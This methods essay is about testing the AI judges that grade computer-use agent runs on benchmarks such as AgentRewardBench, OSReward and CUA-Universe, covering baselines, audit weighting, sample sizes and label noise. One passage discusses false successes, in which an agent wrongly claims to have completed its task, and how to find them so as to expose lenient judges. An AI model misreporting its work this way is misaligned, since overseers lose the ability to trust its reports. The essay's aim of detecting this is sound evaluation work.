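A test set can contain hundreds of failures and still be too easy. Rosset and colleagues report that agents ran out of steps in 707 AgentRewardBench runs, and that annotators labeled 94% of those runs as failures. A simple rule could reject every run that hit the step limit and accept the rest without reading them. The table shows estimates of how well this rule would do, assuming that the counts cover all 1,302 runs and that 26.7% of the runs succeeded, as in the test portion.

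| Judge on AgentRewardBench | Recall | Failures accepted | Precision | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-accept | 100% | 100% | 27% | 0 |
| All-reject | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 |
| Reject if out of steps | 88% | 30% | 51% | 0.58 |
| NNetNav | 82% | 27% | 53% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o (accessibility tree) | 83% | 13% | 70% | 0.70 |

The rule does about as well as NNetNav, which uses a language model to read each run. GPT-4o does better, but some of the failed runs it correctly rejects may also be identifiable by counting steps. Run length is also informative on OSReward, where failed runs are markedly longer than successful ones.

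A judge's specificity also depends on the mix of easy and hard failures in the test set. At its OSReward error rates, GPT-4o would have a specificity of about 88% if a tenth of the failures were hard, and about 57% if half were.

Broken websites and crashed programs add more failures that are easy to spot. A judge can reject a run that ends on a CAPTCHA page without working out whether the agent did the task. Sun and colleagues therefore discarded runs ruined by persistent blocks, network failures or frozen programs, but kept those in which the agent got past a block. Developers who expect broken runs in practice can test judges on them separately.

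False successes, in which an agent wrongly claims to have completed its task, are the most useful failures for exposing a lenient judge. Mohammadi cites a study of them, Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), as evidence that language-model judges struggle to catch such claims. Where software can check the final state, testers can find candidates by keeping runs in which the agent claims success but the check fails. People should then confirm the failures, because the check may be wrong.

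Using agents of different abilities also helps. Sun and colleagues drew part of their training data from phone runs in which a strong agent and a deliberately weaker one attempted the same tasks. These runs supplied roughly 1,000 false successes.

### How OSReward-Hard was selected

Sun and colleagues started OSReward-Hard with 373 candidate runs, mostly ones their three annotators had disagreed on. Reviewers examined each run again and kept 284. They returned the other 89 to the full set, either because the disagreement did not reflect real difficulty or to keep the planned mix of platforms and outcomes. The researchers deliberately raised the share of failures to 70%, compared with 57% in the full set.

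This selection makes the subset good for finding judges' weaknesses but poor for predicting their everyday performance. Accuracy and precision depend on the 70% failure rate the researchers chose. Recall and specificity are also likely to be lower than on ordinary runs, because both the successes and the failures are unusual. Many of the successes reached the goal by a convoluted route, which a strict judge may reject.

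Choosing runs by human disagreement at least avoids singling out a particular judge, as CUAStepBench may do to SeekJudge. But this method leaves out failures that are obvious to people but not to models. Qwen3-VL-30B, for example, accepted about 30% of the OSReward failures outside the hard subset.

### Auditing accepted and rejected runs

Developers who use a judge to select training data may check only the runs it accepted. This check measures precision but not recall or specificity, which also depend on the rejected runs. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, a judge that accepts everything would pass the check with 95% precision.

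*CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked both the runs its judge accepted and the runs it rejected. The judge, built on GPT-5.4, scored runs from 0 to 1 on tasks in 16 desktop applications and accepted those that scored at least 0.75. For each application, three annotators labeled 30 accepted and 30 rejected runs without seeing the judge's scores.

| Annotators' label | 480 accepted runs | 480 rejected runs |
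|---|---|---|
| Full success | 475 | 25 |
| Partial success | 5 | 406 |
| Failure | 0 | 49 |

Shi and colleagues count only full successes as successes, which gives a precision of 99.0%. They also report a "false negative rate" of 5.2%, which is the share of rejected runs that had succeeded (25 of 480). The term normally means the share of successful runs that a judge rejects.

To estimate recall and specificity, testers have to weight the two groups by how often the judge accepts runs. This judge accepted 46% to 59% of runs, depending on the application. With those weights, its recall was about 95% and its specificity about 99%.

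The weights hardly changed the result here, because the judge accepted about half the runs. They matter much more for a lenient judge. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of runs, and an audit of 480 accepted and 480 rejected runs finds these counts:

| | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 480 accepted runs | 384 | 96 |
| 480 rejected runs | 24 | 456 |

An audit with equal numbers of accepted and rejected runs can make a judge that accepts nearly everything look fairly strict. Calculated directly from the table, the judge's specificity is 456/552, or 83%. But among 1,000 ordinary runs, it would accept 950, including 190 failures, and reject 50, including 47.5 failures. Its true specificity is therefore 47.5/237.5, or 20%.

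A judge's scores also depend on how the test defines success. If partial successes counted as successes, the *CUA-Universe* judge would have 100% precision but only about 56% recall.

GPT-5.4 rejected 87% of the failures on OSReward, compared with 99% in this audit. One possible reason is that the *CUA-Universe* judge could use the output of the agent's commands and evidence about the files it exported, while the OSReward judges had only screenshots and the agent's text. The tasks and labeling rules also differed.

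### How many runs a test needs

A judge can make no errors on a small sample and still have a substantial error rate. The step-checking judge in *trajectory-judge* raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs. If its true false alarm rate were *x*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰. That chance is 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% interval, when *x* ≈ 3.6%, so the true rate could plausibly be that high. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of ordinary runs had faults, a false alarm rate of 3.6% would lower the judge's precision from 100% to 55%.

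A judge that accepts none of 100 failed runs could still have a false positive rate as high as 3.6%. Testers would need about 370 failed runs with no false acceptances to bring that upper limit below 1%.

The precision of a specificity estimate depends on the number of failures, not the total number of runs. A judge that rejects 15 of 30 failures has a specificity of 50%, with a 95% interval of 31–69%. If it rejects 150 of 300, the interval narrows to 44–56%.

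These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but several attempts at one task, or several faults planted in one original run, tend to succeed or fail together. Mohammadi allows for this by resampling whole cases, with all their pairs, when calculating intervals for the pooled paired differences.

### Checking the gold labels

Random errors in the human labels make good judges look worse. They can't make a judge that accepts every run seem able to tell successes from failures, because it accepts all the runs in both groups however people label them.

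On AgentRewardBench, two annotators agreed on 89.3% of the runs they both labeled. If each made independent errors at the same rate *e*, they would disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the runs, so a disagreement rate of 10.7% gives *e* ≈ 5.7%. If 26.7% of the runs truly succeeded, a perfect judge tested against one such annotator would have a measured specificity of 98% but a measured recall of only 86%, because about one in seven of the runs the annotator labeled as successes would really be failures.

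An expert re-read 30 runs for Rosset and colleagues that had been labeled successes and had ended within the step limit, and disputed 8 of the labels. In one of the disputed runs, the agent had to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot.

The paper calls this a false positive rate of 27%, but the figure is the share of the human annotators' success labels that the expert rejected, and it doesn't measure an automatic judge. With only 30 runs, the 95% interval is 12% to 46%. The expert applied the team's own guidelines, so some disagreements may reflect a different definition of success. Because the expert reviewed only runs labeled as successes, the check could not find successes that the annotators had wrongly marked as failures.

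Seeing a judge's verdict can also influence the people who label the runs, as when Rosset and colleagues showed annotators the Universal Verifier's reasoning.

| | First labels | After seeing the verifier's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's recall | 38% | 65% |
| Kappa between verifier and people | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Kappa between annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The annotators moved toward the verifier, but their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, did not increase. Their revised labels may still be more accurate, but the paper's main comparison with older judges appears to use them. The figures in that comparison imply about 18 successes, close to the 17 implied by the revised labels and well below the 30 implied by the first ones. Using the revised labels would favor the Universal Verifier, because the annotators had read its reasoning but not that of the other judges.

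Scripts can distort a test even more. On the AgentRewardBench test runs, the benchmarks' scripts rejected about 909 runs, of which about 130 had succeeded according to the experts. A perfect judge would accept those 130, so judged by the scripts it would seem to accept 14% of failures. The GPT-4o judge accepted about the same share of failures when Lù and colleagues compared it with the experts.

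In a pilot study, Sun and colleagues found that even the best judges disagreed with the scripts in existing benchmarks on about a quarter of desktop runs. The judge, the script or the task may be at fault. Scripts can also accept bad runs. Mohammadi cites studies in which checks of the final state gave credit to agents that had not followed the required procedure or had returned nothing.

For OSReward, Sun and colleagues had annotators use the software before labeling runs and write a reason for every verdict. Three annotators agreed on 75% of the runs, and senior reviewers examined the other 282. The team then discarded 109 runs that still had quality problems. These steps make the labels more reliable, but they may make the test set cleaner than the runs a judge will label in practice.

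### A short protocol

1. Collect runs from several agents of different abilities. Remove or separate runs that broken software ruined, and count the false successes.
2. Include a few hundred failures if possible. Report hard cases separately and explain how you chose them.
3. Plant single faults in some successful runs and report the paired difference. Record whether each fault is visible in what the judge reads.
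4. Have at least two people label each run before they see any judge's verdict. Publish how often they agree, and recheck a sample of both labeled successes and labeled failures.
5. If people can label only a sample of the judge's verdicts, include accepted and rejected runs, and weight them by the judge's acceptance rate.
6. Report the numbers of successes and failures, along with recall, the false positive rate and their intervals. Name the model and the version of the software that ran it.
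7. Add an all-accept judge and an all-reject judge as rows in every results table. Their scores follow directly from the numbers of successes and failures, so they cost nothing to include. Where run length predicts failure, add a rule that uses only the length.
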